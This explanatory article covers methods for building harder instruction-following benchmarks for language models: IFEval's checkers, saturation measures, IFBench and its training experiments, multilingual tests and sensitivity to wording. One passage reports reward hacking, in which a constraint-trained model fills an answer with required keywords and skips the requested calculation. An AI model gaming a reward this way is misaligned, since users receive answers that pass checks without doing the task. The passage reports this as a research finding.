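# Methods for constructing harder instruction-following benchmarks for language models

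## What an instruction-following benchmark measures and why harder ones are needed

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a prompt says, including any requirements about the answer's length, layout, and required or forbidden words. An instruction-following benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and a procedure for checking the answers. Developers publish new models' scores on these benchmarks, and researchers use them to see whether a change in training helped. The common starting point is IFEval (Instruction-Following Eval), which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. At the time, GPT-4, one of the strongest models available, failed nearly a quarter of its prompts. By 2025 the best models failed about one in twenty, so benchmark builders have been looking for ways to make the prompts harder.

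### The parts of a test item

One IFEval prompt asks for a blog post of "at least 400 words" on how to sleep well at night. The post about sleep is the task, or the requested content, and the 400-word minimum is a constraint, a condition that the output must meet. The benchmark stores the prompt with a record of the kind of constraint (number of words), the relation (at least) and the value (400). A short program, the checker, takes this record, counts the words in the model's answer and returns a pass or a fail. The score is the share of passes over the whole set.

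The checker ignores the task, so four hundred words on tax law would pass. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another example from IFEval, a prompt that asks for a story told by a man and allows the letter "i" no more than twice. An answer consisting of a single letter gets full marks. Few models answer like that in practice, but a high IFEval score is evidence only that a model met the constraints and does not measure whether the blog post was any good.

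### How Zhou and colleagues built IFEval

Zhou and colleagues chose this narrow scope because human grading is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and a model judge (a language model that decides whether an answer meets a criterion) can make errors that distort the scores. They scored only verifiable constraints, which a short program can check without judgement. Many IFEval prompts ask for something funny, but no program checks for humour because nobody can define it exactly.

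The benchmark has 25 kinds of verifiable constraint. Some require or forbid certain words, or fix how often a word or letter appears. Others restrict the number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Many concern format, such as a set number of bullet points, a title in double angular brackets, highlighted sections, or output in JSON (a structured data format). The rest include constraints on the answer's language and capitalization, a fixed closing phrase, a postscript, a ban on commas, and repeating the request before answering it. Each kind is a template with blanks, so "at least 400 words" and "at most 150 words" belong to the same kind. Zhou and colleagues picked these 25 because they thought them either easy to verify or common in real use. These reasons differ, since people do set word limits but few need the letter "q" to appear fewer than five times.

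The obvious way to produce items is to write a task and staple constraints to the end. This goes wrong in two ways, as Zhou and colleagues point out. The constraints can clash, as when one demands five paragraphs and another allows fewer than 20 words. And if every word limit has the same phrasing, a good score may reflect familiarity with the phrase. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Append one to three randomly chosen constraints to each base request.
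2. Use a language model, prompted with a few examples, to find illogical combinations, and remove them.
3. Use a language model again to rephrase each prompt, so that the wording varies.
4. Check and edit every prompt by hand.

The result is 541 prompts.

### Strict and loose checking, and the two pass rates

Even a word search can wrongly fail an answer. Suppose a request requires an email to end with a certain postscript, and the model writes the postscript in bold. The asterisks that produce bold type now sit inside the phrase, so an exact match fails even though any reader would accept the answer. IFEval therefore has two modes. Strict checking runs the checking program on the answer as written. Loose checking also runs it on copies with the asterisks, the first line (which may only be "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or any combination of these removed. The constraint counts as met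 if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes.

Loose checking removes some false failures but adds some false passes. Another IFEval prompt asks for a post about a trip to Japan in fewer than 300 words. A 310-word answer fails the strict check, but if its first line has 15 words, it passes the loose check, which also tests a copy without that line. The two checks agree on the sleep prompt because removing text never helps an answer reach a minimum. Zhou and colleagues present the loose result as a complement to the strict one.

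There are also two ways to add up the verdicts. The all-constraints pass rate is the share of items on which the answer meets every constraint. The per-constraint pass rate is the share of individual constraints that the answers meet. IFEval's own names for them are prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy, because Zhou and colleagues call each constraint an instruction. Take four of their prompts, and suppose that a model forgets the quotation marks in one answer and lets a comma slip into another:

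| Request, shortened | Constraints | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post on sleep | at least 400 words | 1 of 1 |
| Description of a Pixel phone | at least 400 words; whole answer in double quotation marks | 1 of 2 |
| Joke about a dog-food startup | all capital letters; title in double angular brackets | 2 of 2 |
| Two Tamil films to watch | six asterisks between them; only Tamil; no commas | 2 of 3 |

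The model has met six of eight constraints, a per-constraint rate of 75%, and fully satisfied two of four requests, an all-constraints rate of 50%. If both errors had been in the Tamil answer, the per-constraint rate would still be 75%, but the all-constraints rate would rise to 75%. The per-constraint rate shows how often the model misses a constraint, while the all-constraints rate shows how often a user gets an answer with nothing to fix. The all-constraints rate is usually lower, but it doesn't have to be. A model that broke all three Tamil constraints and no others would meet 62.5% of the constraints and satisfy 75% of the requests.

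Each model gets four scores, one for each combination of checking mode (strict or loose) and rate (all-constraints or per-constraint). In November 2023, GPT-4 had an all-constraints rate of 76.9% under strict checking and 79.3% under loose checking, and per-constraint rates of 83.6% and 85.4%. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, had all-constraints rates of 43.1% and 47.0% and per-constraint rates of 55.8% and 59.1%.

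Later papers differ on which of the four rates they report as the IFEval score. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four, which would give GPT-4 81.3%. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) uses the loose per-constraint rate, which is the highest of the four for both of the original models. GPT-4's highest and lowest rates for the same answers are eight and a half points apart, which is more than the spread among today's leading models.

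### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. IFEval reached that point, or very nearly, in about two years. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models on IFEval after correcting some prompts they found flawed or ambiguous. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the 541 prompts, and the next four models passed between 93.3% and 95.6%. The best model therefore failed 22 prompts and the fifth failed 36.

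Small models have since reached similar scores. In November 2026, the aggregator LLM Reference listed 96.7% on its *IFEval* page for LFM3-1.7B, a Liquid AI model with only 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The developer Sarvam reports an all-constraints strict rate of 96.5% for its own model, which is about sixty times larger. These similar scores don't mean that the two models are equally useful assistants.

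How close is too close? Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, count a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and also near the highest score that the test seems to allow. If the top models merely bunch together at a low score, they speak of stagnation, which a better generation of models may end. Their index of saturation compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

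R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m], and S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, the amount by which it could plausibly vary by chance. S equals 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to SE. Akhtar and colleagues set m, the effective size of the test, to the square root of the number of items so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison.

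IFEval is among the 60 benchmarks in their sample. With the five best scores from Dong and colleagues, the gap is 0.026, SE is about 0.066 and S is about 0.86, which is in the 0.7 to 0.9 band they label high saturation. That label depends heavily on the square root, because S drops to about 0.03, which counts as low, when m is set to the full 541 prompts. Even then, the gap is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 required for the usual 95% test. So the label is debatable, but on either calculation the set is too small to say with confidence that the first model is better than the fifth.

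*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) gives a later date, predicting that the spread among the ten best models on IFEval will shrink below 3 percentage points by December 2027. It will count the forecast as failed if the spread is still above 8 points. The ten highest scores on LLM Reference span five points, from 91.8% to 96.8%, though that list mixes the different IFEval rates. IFEval still works well for models further down the ranking. In tests by Dong and colleagues, an old GPT-3.5 model passed 61.6%. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) likewise calls a single item saturated once the three strongest reference models of a half-year all solve it at the first attempt, and notes that weaker models may still fail it.

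Among top-scoring models, however, a saturated test cannot show which follows instructions best or whether a new release improves on the last one. GPT-5 fails only 22 prompts, so a real improvement could easily go undetected.

Akhtar and colleagues stress that if a benchmark is valid, saturation may simply mean that models have mastered what it measures. For IFEval, that would mean following 25 kinds of simple constraint, at most a few at a time, in one particular phrasing. The same models do markedly worse on IFEval++, where Dong and colleagues add slightly altered versions of each prompt, which gives reason to doubt that the mastery extends much further.

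It is less clear which features of a benchmark delay saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. Age and a small number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Keeping the test items private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence. Benchmarks built from templates also did not differ reliably from the others. Akhtar and colleagues advise builders to focus on more items, harder items and regular updates, and not to expect much from surface variety alone.

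### Broadening and deepening

Harder items are expensive to write by hand, and much of the vocabulary for producing them automatically comes from work on making training data. *WizardLM* (2023) presents one such method, Evol-Instruct, in which ChatGPT rewrites a set of seed requests. In the paper, the seeds are the 52,000 requests in an existing collection called Alpaca, and four rounds of rewriting yield about 250,000 requests. In each round, each request undergoes one of six rewriting operations, chosen with equal probability.

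Five of the operations are "in depth", meaning they make the given request more demanding. For the sleep post, adding constraints might ban the word "bed", deepening might add a question about why each piece of advice works, and concretizing might change the audience from everybody to nurses on night shifts. Increasing the reasoning steps might require a week's sleep plan worked out from a shift rota, and complicating the input might add a table of somebody's sleep data. The rewriting prompt specifies a version only "a bit harder" and allows just 10 to 20 extra words, because a training set full of extremely complex requests would hurt the model's performance elsewhere.

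In the sixth operation, which goes "in breadth", ChatGPT writes a new request in the same domain that covers a rarer subject and is about as long and difficult as the original.

Rewriting sometimes fails, so Evol-Instruct discards a new version on any of four grounds:

- ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing to the old version.
- The model's answer to it contains "sorry" and runs to fewer than 80 words, a sign that the model could not cope.
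- The answer consists of nothing but punctuation and very common words such as "the".
- The new request has copied phrases like "rewritten prompt" from the instructions for rewriting.

The old version then goes back into the pool for another try.

Benchmark builders use similar operations for a different purpose, and the second ground for discarding shows the difference. Training data needs a good answer for every request, so a request that defeats the model is of no use there. In a test, that request may be the most valuable item in the batch, provided that a correct answer exists. Test builders therefore need a solvability filter, which discards items that no answer can satisfy and keeps those that are merely hard. They also have to make sure the checker still matches the text after a rewrite. If a rewrite changes 400 words to 450 and the stored record still holds 400, the checker will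 grade answers against the wrong length.

Broadening a benchmark means varying what its items ask for, or how they word it, while each item stays about as complex as before. New kinds of constraint belong here too, and the later benchmark IFBench relies on them. Deepening means making each item more complex, by adding constraints, by linking them to one another, or by spreading the request over several turns, a turn being one message in a conversation. (Evol-Instruct's own "deepening" is narrower, one operation out of five.) The sleep prompt can go in any of these directions:

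| Method | The sleep request, rewritten | What this version tests |
|---|---|---|
| Broadening: new task | "Describe a new mattress for an online shop in at least 400 words." | Whether the model still meets a familiar constraint when the content changes |
| Broadening: new wording | "I need something for my blog on sleeping well. Don't go under 400 words." | Whether success depends on the phrasing |
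| Deepening: more constraints | "Write a blog post on sleeping well. Use at least 400 words, exactly five paragraphs and no commas." | Whether the model can meet every condition in one answer |
| Deepening: linked constraints | "Write a blog post on sleeping well in at least 400 words. If it mentions coffee, put the last paragraph in capitals; if not, end with a question." | Whether the model works out which condition applies, and where |
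| Deepening: several turns | The user asks for a post of at least 400 words, in a second message for a title, and in a third for a warmer tone. | Whether the model still respects the first message in its last answer |

The original word counter works unchanged for the mattress example and the reworded request. Five paragraphs and no commas need two more small programs, both of which IFEval already has. For the coffee rule, the builder must write a program that searches for the word and uses the result to select which ending to check for. In the conversation, the word counter still works on the final answer, but no short program can check whether the answer's tone has become warmer. To score that, the builder needs a rubric item, which is a yes/no criterion in ordinary language, and usually a model judge to apply it. A model judge can give wrong verdicts, and that risk led Zhou and colleagues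 to limit IFEval to things a program can count.

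## Testing on unseen tasks and unseen kinds of constraint

A model may pass the sleep prompt because it can work out how to meet any reasonable condition, or because its training included thousands of word limits, and its score would be the same in both cases. Some benchmark builders therefore hold that a test is hard in the right way only if the model has not trained for it. On this view, an item can be short and simple, but the builder needs good reason to think the model was never trained on anything like it.

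### Holding out whole kinds of task

Testing on unseen tasks is older than IFEval. In 2021 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, which introduced FLAN, a model that learned to carry out tasks described in words. They took 62 existing datasets, wrote ten phrasings of the instruction for each, and sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by kind of task. The clusters included translation, sentiment analysis (is this review positive?), and natural language inference (does this sentence follow from that one?). To test FLAN on inference, they trained a version without any inference datasets. Leaving out only the test dataset would have been too weak, since the model could have learned the same task from any other inference dataset.

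FLAN, an instruction-tuned model, beat the larger GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, on 20 of 25 datasets. Scores on held-out tasks rose as Wei and colleagues added task clusters to the training. But in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, instruction tuning lowered those scores.

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, also from 2021, Victor Sanh and colleagues used a single fixed split. They trained their model, T0, on eight kinds of task, including summarization and question answering, and tested it on four others, including inference and identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which was about sixteen times larger, on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

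In 2022 Yizhong Wang, Swaroop Mishra and colleagues built a much bigger collection, *Super-NaturalInstructions*, with 1,616 tasks of 76 types, each with a written definition and examples. They reserved 12 of the types, containing 119 English tasks, for testing. Their 11-billion-parameter model scored nearly ten points higher on these tasks than OpenAI's far larger InstructGPT, measured by overlap with reference answers. Training on more tasks improved results, but using more than about 64 examples per task made little difference.

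That last result helped make the method impractical, because if variety makes a model transfer to new tasks, a developer should train on every kind of task available, which leaves little to hold out. Sanh and colleagues had already released a version of T0 trained on three of the four held-out kinds of task. Later in 2022, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google trained on 1,836 tasks, drawn largely from these same collections, and had to remove 44 that were too close to a test they planned to use. Today's assistants learn from conversations about almost anything, and their developers rarely publish the data, so an outsider can't show that a kind of task is missing from it.

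The kinds of task were also not sharply separated. T0 was trained to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, which is similar to deciding whether one follows from the other.

### How Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench

It is easier to come up with a new constraint than a new task. There are only so many ordinary things to do with a text, but a builder can go on inventing rules about its form. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, used this to build IFBench, whose constraints are all absent from IFEval's list of 25. The construction runs as follows:

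1. Collect ideas for constraints. Some came from people outside the team, who described conditions they had tried on models. The team wrote others to cover skills such as counting and copying.
2. Keep only those that a short Python function can check. This left 58 kinds, in groups for counts, ratios, words, sentences, format, copying and a "custom" remainder.
3. Take real user requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, using only requests that its public release does not contain.
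4. Fill in the blanks of a constraint and attach it to a request.
5. Have people check every item for fit, since a rule about code makes no sense on a request for a summary.

IFBench has 300 prompts. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that 256 of them contain one constraint and 44 contain two, so the average IFBench prompt has no more constraints than the average IFEval prompt. Unlike the other constraints, each one in the custom group is already a complete request, such as listing the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order with each on a new line.

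Most of the other constraints would fit the sleep post. For example, IFBench might require each sentence to start with the last word of the one before, or the post to contain two statements for every question.

In the single-turn setting, the request and the constraint arrive together. In the rewrite setting, the conversation already contains a request and an answer, and the user then asks for a new version that meets the constraint. Which setting is harder can depend on the model. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 assistant on single-turn constraints, and it scored 45.9 in the single-turn setting and 71.7 in the rewrite setting. A model they trained in the same way from raw Qwen 2.5, before it had learned to act as an assistant, scored 55.8 in the single-turn setting and 50.0 in the rewrite setting.

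### Whether the gap from IFEval shows overfitting

Scores fell steeply on the new constraints. Models with as few as 2 billion parameters score above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models in early 2025, scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning that they learned to follow its 25 constraints but not constraints in general. A plausible cause is the training data. Developers often make it by attaching constraints to synthetic requests, and Nvidia's report on its Nemotron-4 model describes taking those constraints from IFEval's list.

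Unfamiliarity can't be assumed to explain the whole gap, however, because IFBench was also designed to include difficult constraints. Starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet is harder than avoiding commas, even for someone who has never seen either rule. An intermediate version of Tülu 3 scored 45.3 on IFBench's counting group and 7.0 on its words group, although both groups were outside IFEval's list. Some of the fall from 82 to 29 is surely due to difficulty and some to unfamiliarity, but the two scores alone are not enough to work out how much each contributed.

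A fairer comparison keeps the constraint the same and changes only what the model was trained on. Pyatkin and colleagues did this by varying the values that fill the blanks in a constraint. For example, for the rule "at most N sentences", with N between 1 and 20 in the test, they trained one version of the model on a disjoint range (N from 20 to 40), another on the same range as the test, and a third on a wider range that included the test's values. The version trained on the disjoint range consistently scored lowest on IFEval. The version trained on the wider range did about as well as the one trained on the test's range, and often better.

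A model that had fully learned "at most N sentences" should follow it equally well whichever values of N it was trained on, so this is better evidence of narrow learning than the gap between benchmarks. The evidence still has a weakness, because many ordinary answers have fewer than 20 sentences. A limit of 30 therefore gives the model little practice in stopping early, and the model trained on the disjoint range may have learned less about limits of any size.

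Leaving whole categories of IFEval constraint out of training is also a weak test of transfer when the starting model already handles those categories well. Removing the length or keyword constraints hurt IFEval scores most, while removing those on capital letters or format hardly mattered. The starting model already scored 94.2 on format, against 68.6 on length, so it had little left to learn about format. The small effect of removing format constraints is therefore weak evidence that formatting skill transfers from other constraints.

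### Training on one list and testing on another

If models fail IFBench because they were trained on too few kinds of constraint, training them on more kinds should help, even when none of those kinds is in the test. To test this, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraints, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's 25 to make between 60,000 and 100,000 training prompts. Each prompt has at least one constraint, and they used a table of known conflicts to avoid putting contradictory constraints in the same prompt.

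The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt, the checking programs score each one, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. When a prompt has several constraints, an answer earns a reward for each one it meets. A typical run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight graphics processors, which is little computation by the standards of the field.

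Tülu 3 8B's IFEval score rose to 92.2, as one would expect after training on IFEval's own constraints. Its IFBench score rose by about 19 points, from 25.5 to 44.6 (44.6 is from the results tables; the introduction gives 45.9). The 25.5 is the score of the intermediate version mentioned above, where the new training began. That version had been through DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The finished Tülu 3 scored 28.9.

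Variety in the training data helped here, as it had in the older work on held-out tasks. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than stopping at three, even though IFBench never uses more than two. Adding more of IFEval's constraints to the training data raised IFEval scores but made less difference on IFBench.

How far did the skill have to travel, though? Many of the training constraints are close relatives of the test constraints:

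| In the training list | In the test list |
|---|---|
| Include a palindrome | Include at least 10 palindromes of at least 5 letters |
| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
| Repeat the request without change | Repeat the request but change its first word |
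| Put a keyword at a given word position in a given sentence | The same constraint |

The last row is a direct overlap, and the others are as similar to each other as T0's paraphrase and inference tasks. The gains were also uneven. The words group rose from 7.0 to 48.1, while counting rose only from 45.3 to 53.1. The training did transfer to constraints that the model had not seen in that form, but the experiment tested transfer only to similar constraints, so a 19-point gain can't be assumed for constraints unlike those in the training set.

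A side experiment suggests the same. Pyatkin and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with further DPO, using the same prompts and starting model. Reinforcement learning's advantage was mostly on familiar constraints. It led by ten points on IFEval (89.65 against 79.67) but by only 1.3 on IFBench (30.6 against 29.3).

### What the training cost

The training rewarded the model only for meeting the constraints, and its answers got worse in other respects. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares answers to general requests, the score fell from 33.5 for the DPO starting model to 21.3. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two and a half points, so the model had kept most of its ability but no longer applied it fully to the task.

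In an extreme published example of this, the prompt asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and requires at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, four keywords, and the word "interview" at least five times. The model's answer just repeats the required words in bold, without attempting the calculation. This is over-optimisation, in which a model raises its measured reward by giving up what the reward was supposed to represent. The answer resembles the IFEval response that got full marks with a single letter, except that here optimising for reward produced the failure.

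Pyatkin and colleagues tried to repair this by bringing in a reward model, a second model that scores the general quality of an answer. An answer that satisfied the checker received an extra point if its quality score was above a threshold and lost half a point if it was not. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

| Version | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO starting model | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
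| After training on constraints alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After training on constraints and quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The paper describes the combined version as slightly worse at instruction following. That is fair for IFEval, but on IFBench the combined version kept less than a quarter of the 19-point gain. Training beyond 1,100 steps might have recovered some of the rest, but on these figures much of the IFBench improvement came from neglecting the content.

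*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a different model. Training Qwen 2.5 7B on IFTrain raised its IFBench score from 27.0 to 43.0, but its median answer length on a separate set of prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5, and to 18 with further training. On AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, two tests with richer, human-written criteria, its scores fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points.

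These losses are small, and Goldstein and colleagues were promoting a rival training set that also rewards content. The shorter answers are harder to dismiss. Their own set avoided the problem but changed the IFBench score by only 0.8 points, so they did not find a way to get the IFBench gain without the problem either.

Developers of larger models manage this trade-off through the order of training stages. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put constraint training first because it can harm the qualities that people like in an answer. Later stages reward those qualities and repair the damage with little effect on constraint scores. The finished model scored 82.9 on IFBench and 83.5 on ArenaHard, a judged test of general answers, which suggests that the trade-off in the 8-billion-parameter experiments is not inevitable.

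### Whether published constraints stay unseen

IFBench stopped distinguishing between leading models faster than IFEval did. In June 2026, eleven months after the benchmark appeared, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, dropped it from its overall index, saying it was saturated. As of November 2026, Grok 4.3 led the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The firm uses 294 of the questions and runs each five times, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so the 0.4-point lead amounts to about one question.

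If models could still score well above 83%, Akhtar and colleagues would call this stagnation rather than saturation, but in either case the scores are of little help in choosing between the top models.

Newer models do not always score higher. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's October report on two open models, gives IFBench scores between 70.9 and 74.0, well below the score of Nemotron-Cascade 2, a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model from March. One of the new models scored 72.0 in its standard form and 74.0 in a compressed form. Compression is unlikely to improve a model, so a two-point difference on this test probably means very little.

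The best scores rose from below 50% to above 80% in about a year, partly because models now reason at length before they reply. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, was already the exception among the low scorers of 2025, and Yang and colleagues report higher IFBench accuracy with reasoning switched on. The Nemotron 3.5 models use about 9,000 to 13,000 tokens (word fragments) per IFBench item, enough to draft a sentence, count its words and try again. This part of the rise looks like real progress, because a careful person would also meet such a constraint by drafting and checking.

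Models may also have practised on constraints similar to those in the test. The training data for Nemotron-Cascade 2 includes a constraint type called count_increment_word, which has the same name as one of the 29 types in IFTrain. This is a legitimate use, since Pyatkin and colleagues released IFTrain for training. But for a model trained on IFTrain, the test constraints are new only as variations on what it has practised, in the way that writing 10 palindromes is new to a model that has practised writing one.

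The test items may also have leaked into training data. IFBench's 58 constraints and their checking programs are public, and leakage is fairly common in other benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a music task from another benchmark whose instructions did not mention the four vocal ranges that its hidden test checked. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, still listed all four. Nobody has shown that IFBench's prompts leaked in this way.

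*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes direct contamination, where the test items are in the training data, from "distributional" contamination, where the items are new but their pattern is thoroughly familiar. Keeping the items secret prevents only the direct kind. The distributional kind changes what a score measures without leaving any sign that the score is inflated, and it seems to describe IFBench better in late 2026. Even if a builder wrote 58 more constraints and kept them private, any developer who expected odd rules about words and letters could train on rules of that kind.

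### The same constraints in other languages

A builder can also test a familiar constraint in a new setting. MathIF adds 15 IFEval-style constraints to mathematics problems, and ReasonIF applies its constraints to the model's reasoning instead of its final answer. IFEval++, described in the next section, includes versions that keep the constraint but change the task. Builders can change the language as well.

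*XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow the same constraints in English, Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. Multi-IF had already translated IFEval-style constraints, mostly on format, but XIFBench also covers content, style and situation. GPT-4o proposed constraints for each of 106 varied requests and wrote natural-sounding prompts that included between one and five of them. Two people then removed unclear or culturally narrow items, leaving 465 prompts with added constraints and 93 without. Google Translate translated all 558 into the other five languages.

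Li and colleagues left out constraints that don't apply equally across languages, including the one in the sleep prompt. Chinese has no capital letters, for example, and 400 words is a different amount of text in Swahili than in English. GPT-4o broke the remaining requests into rubric items in English and judged every answer against them, whatever its language. In a back-translation check, only 0.29% of the rubric items had changed in meaning.

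The share of requests on which the answer met every rubric item was:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.1 | 76.7 | 75.8 | 71.7 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 73.3 | 69.2 | 73.8 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.9 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 42.7 | 34.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 67.7 | 63.3 | 57.2 | 51.3 | 10.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.9 | 57.3 | 41.0 | 21.1 | 1.1 |

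The two large open models, Llama and Qwen, have similar scores in English, but in Chinese Llama drops 22 points while Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, drops four. In Swahili, Llama scores far higher than Qwen. Both models were given the same requests and criteria, so how much harder a language makes the test depends on the model, and presumably on its training data.

A low score in Swahili may reflect poor command of the language rather than a failure to follow constraints. Qwen 2.5 7B met only 10% of individual rubric items in Swahili, which suggests it can barely write the language. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini are better evidence about constraint following, since both evidently manage Swahili and still lose 9 to 11 points. Even those figures depend on GPT-4o, which helped write the items, judged the answers and was one of the models tested. It may also read Swahili less reliably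 than English. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may have closed much of the gap.

### Whether the new constraints are contrived

IFBench includes constraints that hardly anyone wants in practice, such as writing a blog post using only words with a prime number of letters. If the benchmark is hard because its constraints are strange, a low score may not matter to users, and a high score may only reflect skill at puzzles.

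Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints may seem unnatural, because many things people really ask for, such as a warmer tone, have no simple check. But some of the constraints came from users, and others isolate skills that ordinary requests also need, such as counting, copying part of a prompt exactly and keeping to a template. They also checked the items by hand and removed those where the request and the constraint conflicted.

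Another reason to include odd constraints is that developers train models on what users commonly ask for, so natural constraints soon become familiar. A benchmark builder who wants constraints that models have not been trained on has to accept some odd ones.

There is some evidence that the odd constraints measure something useful. *ComplexIF* (2026) compared seven open-weight models on IFBench and on its own very different test, which spreads many constraints over conversations of several turns. All seven scored lower on the longer test, but the two tests ranked them similarly. The rank correlation (1 means identical order) was 0.82 for IFBench's strict all-constraints rate and at least 0.93 for its other three rates. Seven models are few, and stronger models tend to do better on most tests, but a pure puzzle test would be less likely to produce such similar rankings.

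Scores on different tests can stop agreeing when a developer trains hard for one of them. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 82.9 on IFBench, compared with 70.2 for Qwen3.5-35B, a model of similar size. On MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps track of instructions and earlier details over a conversation, Yang and colleagues report 45.3 for Nemotron-Cascade 2, their own model, and 60.0 for Qwen3.5-35B.

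## Asking for the same thing in different words

Besides adding new tasks and constraints to test how far a model's skill extends, a benchmark builder can reword requests that models already handle. Someone who wants a long post on sleep may write "at least 400 words", "no fewer than 400 words" or "don't go under 400 words", and all three mean the same thing. The reasoning behind this method is that a model that follows one version but fails another has not shown that it can reliably follow word limits, only that it can answer one particular prompt. If a benchmark includes only the wording that the model follows, it gives that model the same score as one that would pass all three.

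### New instructions for familiar models

Early evidence came from models trained on large collections of written instructions, such as the FLAN and T0 families. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) tested whether these models depended on the phrasings in their training data. They recruited 36 graduate students in natural language processing, who wrote 319 new instructions for 75 tasks. The tasks were the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 18 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a mixed collection. The researchers scored five models on the same questions from 71 of the tasks, using instructions from the models' own training sets and then the students' instructions.

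All five models did worse overall with the unfamiliar instructions. Flan-T5-11B fell from 61.4% to 59.2%, and Alpaca-13B from 49.1% to 43.9%. Sun and colleagues put the average loss at more than five points, though the five models in their results table lost 3.8 on average. The losses varied widely by task. No model lost more than 2.2 points on MMLU, but Alpaca-7B fell from 32.1% to 16.4% on sorting texts into several categories.

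A likely reason is that the students' MMLU instructions were similar to those used in training, since there are few ways to ask for a choice of A, B, C or D. Sun and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of new and familiar instructions were closer together for MMLU than for BIG-bench.

Their oddest result was that Flan-T5-11B did better, on average across seven BIG-bench datasets, with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar instruction for the right one, provided the wrong instruction called for the same answer format. The model apparently relied more on the familiar wording than on its meaning. Larger Flan-T5 models, up to 11 billion parameters, had the problem as badly as small ones, but all of these models are small and old by current standards.

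Comparing a model's scores on two phrasings of an instruction is informative only if nothing except the wording changes. *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* (Ni, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reported a 9.9-point loss for Flan-T5-11B on unfamiliar instructions. But the familiar version was a multiple-choice question, while the unfamiliar one asked the model to classify the relationship between two names. The form of the task changed too, so the loss can't be attributed to wording.

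### Scoring a model over many wordings

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger study, with 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test instances. For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about 200 new wordings per task, and an annotator removed the bad ones. The instructions for the other 14 came from a set that Sun and colleagues had collected.

Ten tasks were small language exercises, such as writing a word that lacks a given letter. These resemble IFEval's letter constraints, and the models reacted to tiny edits in them:

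| Model | Edit to the instruction | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | "excludes the letter" becomes "lacks the letter" | 19% | 81% |
| Flan-T5-large | the same edit | 54% | 12% |
| Falcon-7B | "does not contain" becomes "does not have" | 81% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | "Create a word" becomes "Create a term" | 81% | 42% |

Mizrahi and colleagues chose these examples because they are extreme. Still, the first two rows show why a benchmark builder can't solve the problem by finding the best wording, since the edit that greatly improved one model's performance badly hurt another's. The choice of wording can therefore decide which model scores higher. In 15 of the 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found two valid wordings under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders.

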